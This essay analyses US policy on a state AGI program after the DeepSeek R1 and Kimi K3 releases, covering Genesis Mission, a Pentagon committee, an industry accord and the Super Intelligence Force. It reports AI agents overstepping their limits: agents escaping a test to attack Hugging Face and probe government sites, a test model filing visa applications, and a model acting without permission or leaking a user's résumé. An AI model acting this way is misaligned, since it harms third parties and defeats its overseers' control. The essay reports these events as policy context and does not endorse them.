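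Chessen and Martell, a former diplomat and a former head of the Pentagon's AI office, published their case for an Apollo-style program on 22 April 2025. Their essay starts from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation and does not mention DeepSeek. They agreed that the country needed a megaproject, but thought that a secret military one would destroy the public trust that the use of AI depends on. They gave the example of nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost the public's confidence partly because people associated it with the bomb. High construction costs also held nuclear power back, so the example supports their argument less clearly than they suggest.

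Chessen and Martell also doubted that the United States would win a race of giant construction projects, because China was adding electricity generation five times as fast. They expected the country that used AGI most widely to gain the most. Their Apollo-style program would therefore help schools and small businesses adopt AI, build shared national datasets, expand nuclear power and conduct diplomacy with China. It would also pay for research into methods the companies were neglecting, in case China reached AGI by a different route. It could pass the test on money, but it might fail the one on concentration because it would spread its effort so widely. They admitted that the program might seem unrealistic while the administration was shrinking the federal government.

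The commission's November 2025 report made 28 recommendations and did not renew the call for an AGI program. The commission recommended that Congress set a national goal for quantum computing. Advisory bodies often prefer new ideas to old ones, so the omission is only weak evidence that the commissioners had changed their minds. By then Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who had warned that China was racing toward AGI, was a senior official at the State Department. The idea had at least one sympathizer in the administration but still made no progress.

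### Would a crash program invite sabotage?

The best-known argument against a Manhattan Project for AGI is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, about six weeks after R1. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Two months earlier, the think tank Schmidt chairs had urged the new president to start a national AGI program. That plan involved several parallel efforts, whereas the paper opposes a single crash program to reach superintelligence first.

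They argue that China would have good reason to stop an open American attempt to build a superintelligence. A country that alone controlled one could dominate all the others, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. China could quietly corrupt a training run by hacking, sabotage the power supply or, as a last resort, destroy the data center with missiles. A crash program might therefore provoke an attack that ends it.

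Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want Washington to maintain that standoff, keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other hostile users, and build up American chipmaking.

Harris and Harris accepted much of this. They too expected sabotage, and everyone they interviewed agreed that China would notice a superintelligence data center because of its electricity use. But they thought China would attack any American lab that came close to superintelligence, whether or not the government owned it, and that a private lab would be the easier target.

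The disagreement is largely about whether a state project would look more threatening to Beijing than the private race already does. An official program would remove any doubt about American intentions. But Chinese officials already see American labs selling their models to the Pentagon, and may not care much about the legal difference between a private lab and a state one.

The response to R1 suggests a weakness in the sabotage argument. A government that wants to stop a rival just in time has to know how far the rival has got. Washington took more than eight months to publish an evaluation of R1, which anyone could download, and judging an unreleased model inside a secret facility would be far harder. The argument also does not seem to have influenced the administration, which said it was staying out of AI research because it had faith in private companies.

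### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed the order that came closest to the language of a crash program. It describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", from which the Energy Department and its laboratories grew. Its purpose is much more modest, to speed up scientific discovery with AI through what TRT World quotes as a "dedicated, coordinated national effort".

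The Energy Department leads the work. It is building what the order calls the American Science and Security Platform, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services, AI models and the federal government's enormous collection of scientific data. Scientists train models on measurements the laboratories have gathered over decades. The models then propose designs or experiments, people or robots test them, and the results go back into training. The order gave the department 90 days to list the available computing power and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models.

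FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP* describes the White House science office and the Energy Department as running the Genesis Mission together. *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025) describes the companies and universities as partners who help turn government data into discoveries. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. These agreements were promises to collaborate and did not put the companies under federal orders.

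Funding for the order depended on what Congress appropriated. In December the department announced a little over $320 million for the first projects, about a third of one percent of spending in a peak Apollo year, scaled to today's economy.

R1 can explain little of this. The Energy Department had already proposed a similar program, FASST, in July 2024, and Trump's order describes a race for technological dominance without naming a rival. But if Washington ever wanted a state AGI program, Genesis would be the obvious place to start, since it already has the computers, the data and the agreements with companies. It also belongs to the department that Harris and Harris thought would have to own a superintelligence project.

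### A Pentagon committee on AGI

Congress explicitly addressed AGI in the defense law it passed in December 2025, which also restricted the use of DeepSeek in intelligence and national security systems. Section 1535 required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, by 1 April 2026.

The committee has to forecast how AI might develop toward AGI, assess what China and other adversaries are doing, and draft a policy for how the Pentagon would adopt and control systems far more capable than today's. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee expires at the end of that year.

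The AI Futures Steering Committee studies AGI but has no mandate to build anything. It could still matter, since the Manhattan Project also grew out of a committee, and this one is the closest equivalent Washington has. An alarming forecast from it could carry some weight with Congress.

### What led to the White House accord

In 2026 the government shifted its attention toward the dangers of American models, which it addressed mostly through voluntary arrangements. Under a June order, the government asked developers to let federal agencies examine their most advanced systems up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, with the National Security Agency running classified tests, according to SOFX. In July the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a joint effort with industry to find and patch software flaws using "existing authorities and resources".

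Then the companies' own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, caused a series of incidents. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking an isolated hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman agreed.

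Trump responded later that month by announcing that he would create an AI force, which MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* describes as an answer to calls for more safeguards. He also promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and said the existing criminal and civil courts could deal with any wrongdoing.

On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced an industry accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president, at the event, praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities, create internal teams to do this, hire outside auditors and have an independent committee oversee the teams, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). Trump called the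 accord "morally binding", which means nobody can sue to enforce it.

The sequence of events suggests that American incidents, and the public alarm that followed, led to the accord. The dates alone do not prove this, because the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face, and that release may also have influenced the accord. The accord's content is better evidence. Auditors and board committees at American companies would do nothing to slow Moonshot or DeepSeek, so a government alarmed mainly by Kimi K3 would be unlikely to start with them.

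Domestic politics also mattered. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* cites the approaching midterm elections, fears about jobs and widespread anger over data centers and electricity prices.

In the autumn of 2026, officials cited competition with China mainly as a reason to leave AI companies alone. Trump rejected more regulation, saying it would hurt the United States in that competition. Scott Kupor, one of the officials he chose to lead the new force, made a similar argument against slowing AI down. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying that there is "no magical kill switch" and that adversaries would carry on. The trigger hypothesis predicts instead that fear of a rival will draw the government into AI development.

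### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

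The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The charter gave it a 120-day term, which ends around 12 February 2027 unless Trump extends it. By then it must report to him on AI's risks, the government's role and, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the potential consequences of too much regulation.

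CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* relays Clayton's account of how the leaders divided the work:

- Michael's committee develops a system for labs to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- Kupor's committee covers critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson's committee covers law enforcement and corporate responsibility.
- Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on carrying out the accord.

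The Force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, which David Sacks is leading. According to the White House, the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting.

The Super Intelligence Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That week its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The Force cannot punish anyone itself, and Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing.

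Those agencies have some power over a voluntary pledge. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so a company that publicly promised an outside audit and then skipped it might face a case. The Justice Department created its own task force to organize its AI cases and deal with the Super Intelligence Force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the misuse of AI by foreign states among the department task force's concerns.

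On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of the meeting. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The officials and companies also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries relevant to encryption, and repeated the government's view that these pose no immediate and widespread threat.

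This is a modest record for two months, but the Force had adopted its charter only seven weeks earlier and could not have done much more. Public accounts of the Force mention no budget or dedicated staff, and its leaders all have other full-time jobs. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the role carried. Representative Lori Trahan, another Democrat, objected that Congress had not authorized the Force.

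In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project proposed an "AI czar" who would oversee a government computing cluster. Clayton informally holds that title but does not oversee such a cluster. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that the Force will not operate as an AI research laboratory.

### Does a state AGI program exist?

The Force's name makes the goal test harder to apply. On the day of the accord, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in documents that the law does not govern. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) describes the order as a change of terminology. So when Trump says the Force will keep America ahead in super intelligence, he means AI in general.

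The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November, and the office's leader spoke of using "sovereign Super Intelligence" to achieve military superiority. The office kept its existing programs and contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The word "superintelligence" appeared often on federal websites in late 2026, but the sites listed no project to build one.

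The table applies the four tests to the main candidates.

| Candidate | Money or compulsion | Federal direction | AGI as the goal | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Fails: about $320 million at first | Passes for the national laboratories, but companies join by agreement | Fails: scientific discovery | Passes: the Energy Department leads |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Fails: pays for studies only | Fails: directs no research | Partial: studies AGI but does not build it | Fails: no work to concentrate |
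| White House accord | Fails: companies pay | Fails: companies choose what to build | Fails: safety controls | Fails: each company runs its own |
| Super Intelligence Force | Fails: no announced budget | Fails: coordinates policy | Fails: AI in general | Partial: one body, but no research program |

As of early December 2026, the United States had no state AGI program. Genesis came closest, passing two tests. Even together, the candidates did not amount to one. The Energy Department had the laboratories, the Pentagon committee had AGI as its subject, and the companies had the money, but no official directed all of them toward building AGI.

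A secret program could in theory escape this kind of check. But a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need enormous amounts of electricity and chips, and the specialists Harris and Harris interviewed all said that nobody could hide one from China. Journalists and members of Congress would probably notice it too. The government may well have smaller classified AI projects, but they would not meet the funding criterion for a state AGI program.

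The Pentagon committee and the Force are due to report within two weeks of each other in early 2027, and either could recommend a larger federal role. So far the Force's leaders have talked about checking what the companies build, not about the government building anything itself.

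## A second Chinese surprise: Kimi K3 in July 2026

Apollo followed the Soviet Union's second great success in space, Gagarin's flight, so a second Chinese surprise can show whether alarm in Washington builds up in the same way. It came on 16 July 2026, a year and a half after R1, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. Officials reacted more angrily than they had to DeepSeek. Within a week they had accused Moonshot of copying an American model and using banned chips, and had threatened sanctions. By early December they had carried out very few of their threats, and the press had not reported that they were considering a state AGI program.

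### A near-frontier model at a near-frontier price

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and can work with a million tokens of text at once. It scored 57 on that summer's version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga also reports two tests of longer office tasks. K3 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on one, which is drawn from paid work in many occupations. Only Fable 5 beat K3 on the other, which asks for the spreadsheets, presentations and memos that a business project needs. An outside firm published these scores, whereas the claim that R1 matched o1 rested at first on DeepSeek's own figures.

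K3 did not have R1's startlingly low price, as Taboga's figures for six models show. The cost of running every test in the index accounts for some models writing far more than others to reach an answer.

| Model | Output price ($ per million tokens) | Cost of running the index ($) | Speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 50.00 | 5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.00 | 3,753 | 58 |
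| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.00 | 3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | 15.00 | 2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | 4.40 | 712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 6.00 | 640 | 52 |

Moonshot charged half as much per output token for K3 as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas R1 had cost a twenty-seventh as much per token as o1-preview. K3 also used about 130 million tokens to complete the index, twice as many as the median model, so its finished work cost only 29 percent less than Sol's. It was the slowest of the six. Within days of the release, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which passed K3 to top the index.

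### A selloff that hit different companies

The S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent between the close on 15 July and the close on 17 July, as much as on the day of the DeepSeek selloff. Nvidia fell 4.6 percent, compared with 17 percent in January 2025. The worst losses were in China, where shares in the AI developer Zhipu fell 35.1 percent and those of its competitor MiniMax fell 17.1 percent. Until K3 came out, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model on the AI model index.

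Taboga concludes that R1 made investors question how many chips AI would need, while K3 showed them that one more company could sell a near-frontier model at the going price. That is worst for companies that sell similar models and little else. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also build AI models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares moved much less.

He gives less attention to another difference from January 2025. Alphabet fell 6.5 percent and Meta 5.2 percent, both more than Nvidia, although Meta had gained on the day of the first selloff. That is closer to what one would expect if investors had begun to doubt American model builders' lead. Futures tied to OpenAI, which was not yet publicly traded, fell 5 percent, but they trade on cryptocurrency exchanges where prices may be unreliable.

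None of this measures K3's effect, because companies were also reporting earnings, investors were already marking down chip stocks for other reasons, and the war between the United States and Iran flared up again in the same days. The matching falls in the S&P 500 may well be a coincidence.

### Washington's first three weeks

Kimi K3 came out on Thursday, 16 July, and by Monday, 20 July, Axios was reporting that officials were again looking for ways to steer American companies away from Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists limits on government purchasing, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure, which might discourage companies from using the models even without an outright ban.

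On Tuesday Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese AI developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). He said the government could punish companies it found guilty of stealing intellectual property by distilling American models.

On Wednesday Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell line, which Nvidia may not sell to China. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. That week BIS confirmed to The Information, a technology news site, that it was formally investigating Moonshot and other Chinese companies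 over their use of such chips.

On Friday 24 July, Homeland Security Secretary Mullin signed the order that removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies. The order had been in preparation since before K3. The first actual ban came the next week, but it was on Chinese robots that walk on two or four legs. The White House said it wanted to protect the construction of American AI infrastructure.

The pressure eased on 4 August, when officials told American AI companies in a closed meeting that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the government's new safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The testing was voluntary, so Moonshot could have declined anyway. Still, less than three weeks after K3, Washington was asking American companies to submit their best models for review, but not Moonshot, which it had accused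 of theft.

In January 2025, Trump called R1 a positive development if its low cost was real. The officials who spoke about K3 described it as the product of theft and smuggling. Their response sounds more alarmed, but it also makes K3 look like weaker evidence of China's own ability. A government that believes this account will want to guard its models and chips, but has less reason to think its own research is too slow.

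### The argument over a general ban

White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick spent weeks discussing whether to intervene, according to a New York Times account summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. They considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models.

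Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reports the view that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. This view is more convincing for small models than for K3. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, too much for any single chip, so most businesses would have to use it through a cloud provider. The government can regulate the few large providers.

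Officials had considered doing this a year earlier. They discussed an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to The Week's *AI: China’s ‘open-weight’ models might be the future*. Nobody can reliably find a hidden backdoor in a model, so no careful company could have given that guarantee, and the order would have worked much like a ban on hosting.

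The opposition was quick and well organized. On 22 July, the day of Kratsios's accusation, the Little Tech Association sent the administration a letter from 179 startups. The startups argued that cutting them off from foreign models would protect established companies and "function as a tax on intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, who still had influence with Trump, wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that Trump's light regulation was working. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models.

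Most of the participants had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models and were preparing to go public, pressed for restrictions on national security grounds. Nvidia, which sells chips to whoever runs a model, campaigned against them alongside Microsoft, Google and Meta. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. Dean Ball, who had organized the writing of Trump's AI Action Plan and now worked for OpenAI, described the Chinese approach as "full AI communism" because it treats AI as public infrastructure rather than a product to sell.

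The security case did not depend wholly on those interests. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 can be too eager when instructions are unclear and may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. An earlier version of Kimi had disclosed one user's résumé to a stranger. A company that hosts K3 on its own machines avoids leaks from Moonshot's service, but the model can still act without permission. That risk justifies limiting what K3 can do inside a company's systems more than it justifies a ban.

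After the outcry, the administration set aside strong measures for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Trade diplomacy probably also helped the opponents of such measures. Industry officials had not expected any tough action before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September.

### How good is the evidence of copying?

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation in February 2026, five months before K3. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said these focused on coding, the use of software tools and reasoning through multi-step tasks. Moonshot later reported K3's best results in the same areas.

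In September Anthropic raised its count to nearly 200 million exchanges and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The increase might reflect more copying or simply better detection. OpenAI separately said that it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI" is short for "super intelligence".)

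All these counts come from companies that compete with Moonshot, and no court has ruled on them. But a person familiar with Moonshot's development gave them some support, telling Reuters in November that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because getting data out of Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder, as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported. If that is true, Moonshot routinely distilled American models. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, but that does not rule out that it also used distilled data.

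DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, so 3.4 million exchanges, even if most were useless, could have supplied a great deal of material for the last stages of training. They could not have replaced pre-training, which takes trillions of tokens and most of the computing power. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly told VOA that blocking distillation would mainly slow updates to existing models, while limits on computing would hurt the long training runs behind a new flagship.

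Copying also works poorly for the long tasks at which K3 did well. Suppose a model that imitates another has a small chance ε of departing from its teacher's path at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it departs at least once in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a model imitating a teacher has a 1 percent chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error is about 10 percent over 10 steps and 63 percent over 100. The model has only seen examples of the teacher doing well, so it has not learned how to recover from a mistake, and one error tends to lead to more. Reinforcement learning avoids much of this problem because the model practices on situations that its own mistakes produce. Taboga therefore doubts that copying a teacher's answers can transfer its full ability, though he allows that it can raise benchmark scores. A company can also distill first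 and then use reinforcement learning.

The public evidence makes it likely that Moonshot took large amounts of output from American models, but nobody has shown that this explains K3's rank. Kratsios's narrower claim, that Moonshot distilled Fable, remains unproven. The February figures don't directly support it, because they cover Claude models in general and an earlier period.

The accusation about chips also has only partial support. Reuters' source on Moonshot's operations said the company rents the computing power it trains on and prefers providers outside China. The Information reported in November that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Both reports fit Kratsios's account of rented GB300s in Thailand, but neither shows that Moonshot acquired such servers itself. Buying them would have been a clearer violation than renting them,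 because the legal status of renting was uncertain until November.

### Which threats had become rules by December

On 18 November, four months after K3, Reuters reported that American officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies (carried by Hindustan Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). The Treasury and Kratsios's office were still discussing the mildest proposal, a rule requiring US firms to disclose their use of Chinese AI.

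Bessent's threat did not lead to sanctions on Moonshot. In October the State Department did sanction five Chinese companies over AI secrets, but that case concerned Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer charged in 2024 with stealing the company's trade secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that this was the first time Washington had used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act against Chinese organizations. The case shows that Washington was willing to use the law during a trade truce. It is less clear that the law covers distillation, in which a company collects answers that a model's owner sends to its customers.

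Moonshot also stayed off the Entity List. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that no open-weight developer had been listed over distillation by mid-October. On 23 November the Commerce Department listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the major Chinese AI developer Alibaba, together with Megaspeed and six other entities in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. The charge against Apex concerned chips and the scandal at Nvidia, not K3. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips.

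Washington came closest to carrying out a threat with the November rule on renting chips abroad, which covers the method Kratsios accused Moonshot of using. K3 probably had some influence on the rule, since Bessent, who had led the July threats, runs one of the two bodies that wrote it. But the loophole was years old, and the scandal at Nvidia explains the timing better.

The rule could hurt Moonshot badly. Reuters' source said the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, and that its next flagship, K4, might slip to mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, though the rule applies to data centers anywhere. Operators already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license, according to BIS guidance of 1 December, so the effect depends on how many licenses BIS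 grants.

Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place," according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). A day earlier, a House committee had revealed that by May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, although Nvidia had shipped few of its approved chips.

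The American companies did more than the government to stop distillation. Anthropic stopped letting users edit earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract its models' reasoning. Zhipu's next flagship missed its planned November release partly because such safeguards had become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Washington had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation by mid-October.

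### R1 and K3 side by side

| | R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the frontier | Level with o1 in mathematics and behind it in most other areas; estimates run from two to eight months | Third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two American models; Claude Opus 5 overtook it within days |
| Market reaction | S&P 500 −1.5%, Nvidia −17.0% | S&P 500 −1.5%, Nvidia −4.6%, Zhipu −35.1% |
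| Official reading | Trump: a "wake-up call" for industry, and good news if the low cost was real | Kratsios and Bessent: theft of American technology and evasion of chip controls |
| Instruments proposed | Tighter chip controls, bans on government devices, the Entity List, federal testing of foreign models | Sanctions, the Entity List, a ban on dealings with American cloud companies, disclosure by users |
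| Instruments adopted | A license requirement for the H20, reversed within months; device bans; tests by CAISI | No measure against Moonshot itself; the November rule on overseas computing, which also had other causes |
| Calls for a state program | Three new proposals in the following months, none adopted | None among the options officials were reported to be debating; in November two House chairmen proposed a national initiative for American open-weight models |

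## Why no state AGI program followed: the explanations compared

China surprised Washington twice in eighteen months, and neither surprise led to a state AGI program. There are at least seven plausible reasons, and most are partly true, so this section compares how much each one explains. An explanation deserves credit if it correctly predicts something besides the absence of a program. Saying that the administration didn't want a program fits the facts but explains almost nothing, because it predicts only that absence.

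The explanations also differ on where the process leading from surprise to a state program stopped. Some imply that officials never saw the right kind of threat. Others allow for real alarm but imply that the process stopped later, when people demanded action or when the government chose among its options.

### R1 caught up but did not lead

The simplest explanation is that R1 was not frightening enough. Two of DeepSeek's competitors told the White House roughly this in March 2025, when it was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, called R1 noteworthy "as a gauge of the state of this competition" rather than for its abilities, which he thought at best equal to those of several American models. Anthropic (2025) wrote that DeepSeek showed no direct capabilities relevant to national security. These statements are more credible because both companies wanted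 help from Washington and had a reason to exaggerate the danger.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark later told the House China committee that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six, but that his company's tests found no abilities that would create materially new national security risks (Clark 2025, *Questions for the Record*). The clearer difference was in what the models were willing to answer. Of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, the updated R1 refused four, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. This difference is a good reason to test foreign models, but answering more of these questions does not necessarily mean that R1 knows more.

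If this was the reason, officials who acted against DeepSeek should have cited something other than the model's power, and a display of dangerous ability from any country should have prompted a stronger reaction. Both happened. The Homeland Security order against DeepSeek did not cite the model's abilities, and the Super Intelligence Force followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But the Force builds nothing itself, so the attack led to oversight rather than a state program.

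A lack of alarm can't explain why the House China committee didn't call for a state AGI program. The committee thought the American lead had shrunk to about three months and called DeepSeek a profound threat, but it asked for chip controls and monitoring.

R1 also revealed China's ability to train its own AI researchers, much as Sputnik revealed a Soviet rocket. In Economy and Zegart (2025), a conversation between two scholars at the Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart describes tracing the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's five papers. Her research assistant found good data on 201 of them, more than half of whom had never trained outside China. Zegart called the episode a "near miss" because it surprised the CIA, although Stanford's computer scientists had followed DeepSeek for years. She took it as evidence that the race was to get models adopted around the world, not to invent them first. She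 recommended better mathematics teaching, computing power for universities and closer work with allies. Even someone who thought R1 was very important could reasonably conclude that a Manhattan Project was the wrong response.

According to this explanation, the signal did not lead to a sense of threat. That fits R1 well but Kimi K3 less well, because K3 ranked third in the world and officials responded with accusations and threats of sanctions.

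### Companies were already paying for the race

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, gave the best statement of the second explanation in August 2025. In a post reproduced in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he wrote that five major American companies were competing vigorously at the frontier and that this "helps America win the AI race". Analysts at Wedbush had said something similar during the selloff, and the companies' capital spending soon passed anything the government had spent on Apollo, even as a share of the economy. If the president thought the work was already under way, he had little reason to ask Congress for $100 billion a year.

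One would then expect the government to concentrate on what companies can't easily buy, and it did offer federal land and faster permits. One would also expect it to move public money toward research that companies neglect, but the administration proposed deep cuts to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of that research.

The private-money explanation also addresses only one of the four tests for a state AGI program. The people who wanted a program mostly wanted control and security. Harris and Harris, whose plan already relied on investors' money, would not have regarded high private spending as a substitute. That spending could even add to their main worry, because five competing companies hold five sets of secrets for Chinese spies to steal. So private money helps explain why Congress didn't fund a megaproject, but it doesn't explain well why officials didn't take charge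 of one that investors were already funding.

The companies were also not certain that private money would be enough. Lehane supported tax credits, loans, a sovereign wealth fund and government commitments to buy computing power, though he may have wanted cheap capital even if private money was sufficient. But Chessen and Martell noted in 2025 that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027, about as much as a peak year of Apollo would cost today. If costs rise that far and investors lose patience, the availability of private money will no longer be a reason to leave the work to companies.

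### Dislike of central control

Officials often said publicly that they wanted government to get out of the way. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". At the launch of the Action Plan in July, Fortune (2025) quoted him saying that "if we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders".

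Neither remark rules out a state program. A government can free private companies from rules and still run its own laboratory, as the United States does with nuclear weapons and did with rockets. Sacks's post is better evidence, because he was glad that the country had avoided an outcome "that vests all power and control in a single entity". A state AGI program needs one organization or one chain of command, so he came close to objecting to such a program.

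A general preference for small government does not fit the Trump administration's other actions. The administration bought a tenth of Intel, claimed a share of Nvidia's revenue from China and ordered a national missile shield. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of American AI firms, ready to use investment and executive authority as well as regulatory inaction. The three executive orders issued with Trump's Action Plan fit that description. They dealt with "woke AI" in government, permits for data centers and exports of American AI. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, points out that the orders bind federal agencies, while the plan itself does not.

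So the smaller-government explanation fails, but a narrower one is still plausible. Senior officials did not want one body, public or private, in charge of AI. They kept to this position in September 2026, when Trump chose a voluntary accord after the companies' own agents had caused serious incidents.

It is harder to say whether a different president would have acted differently. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its Manhattan Project while Biden was in office. *The Manhattan Trap* (January 2025), a paper that argues against a race to superintelligence, notes that such ideas were gaining influence but had not yet significantly affected military or industrial policy. Biden's administration was much more willing to regulate AI than Trump's, and it did not take up the proposal either. But it had only two months left in office, so its inaction is weak evidence.

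### Chip controls and bans were ready to use

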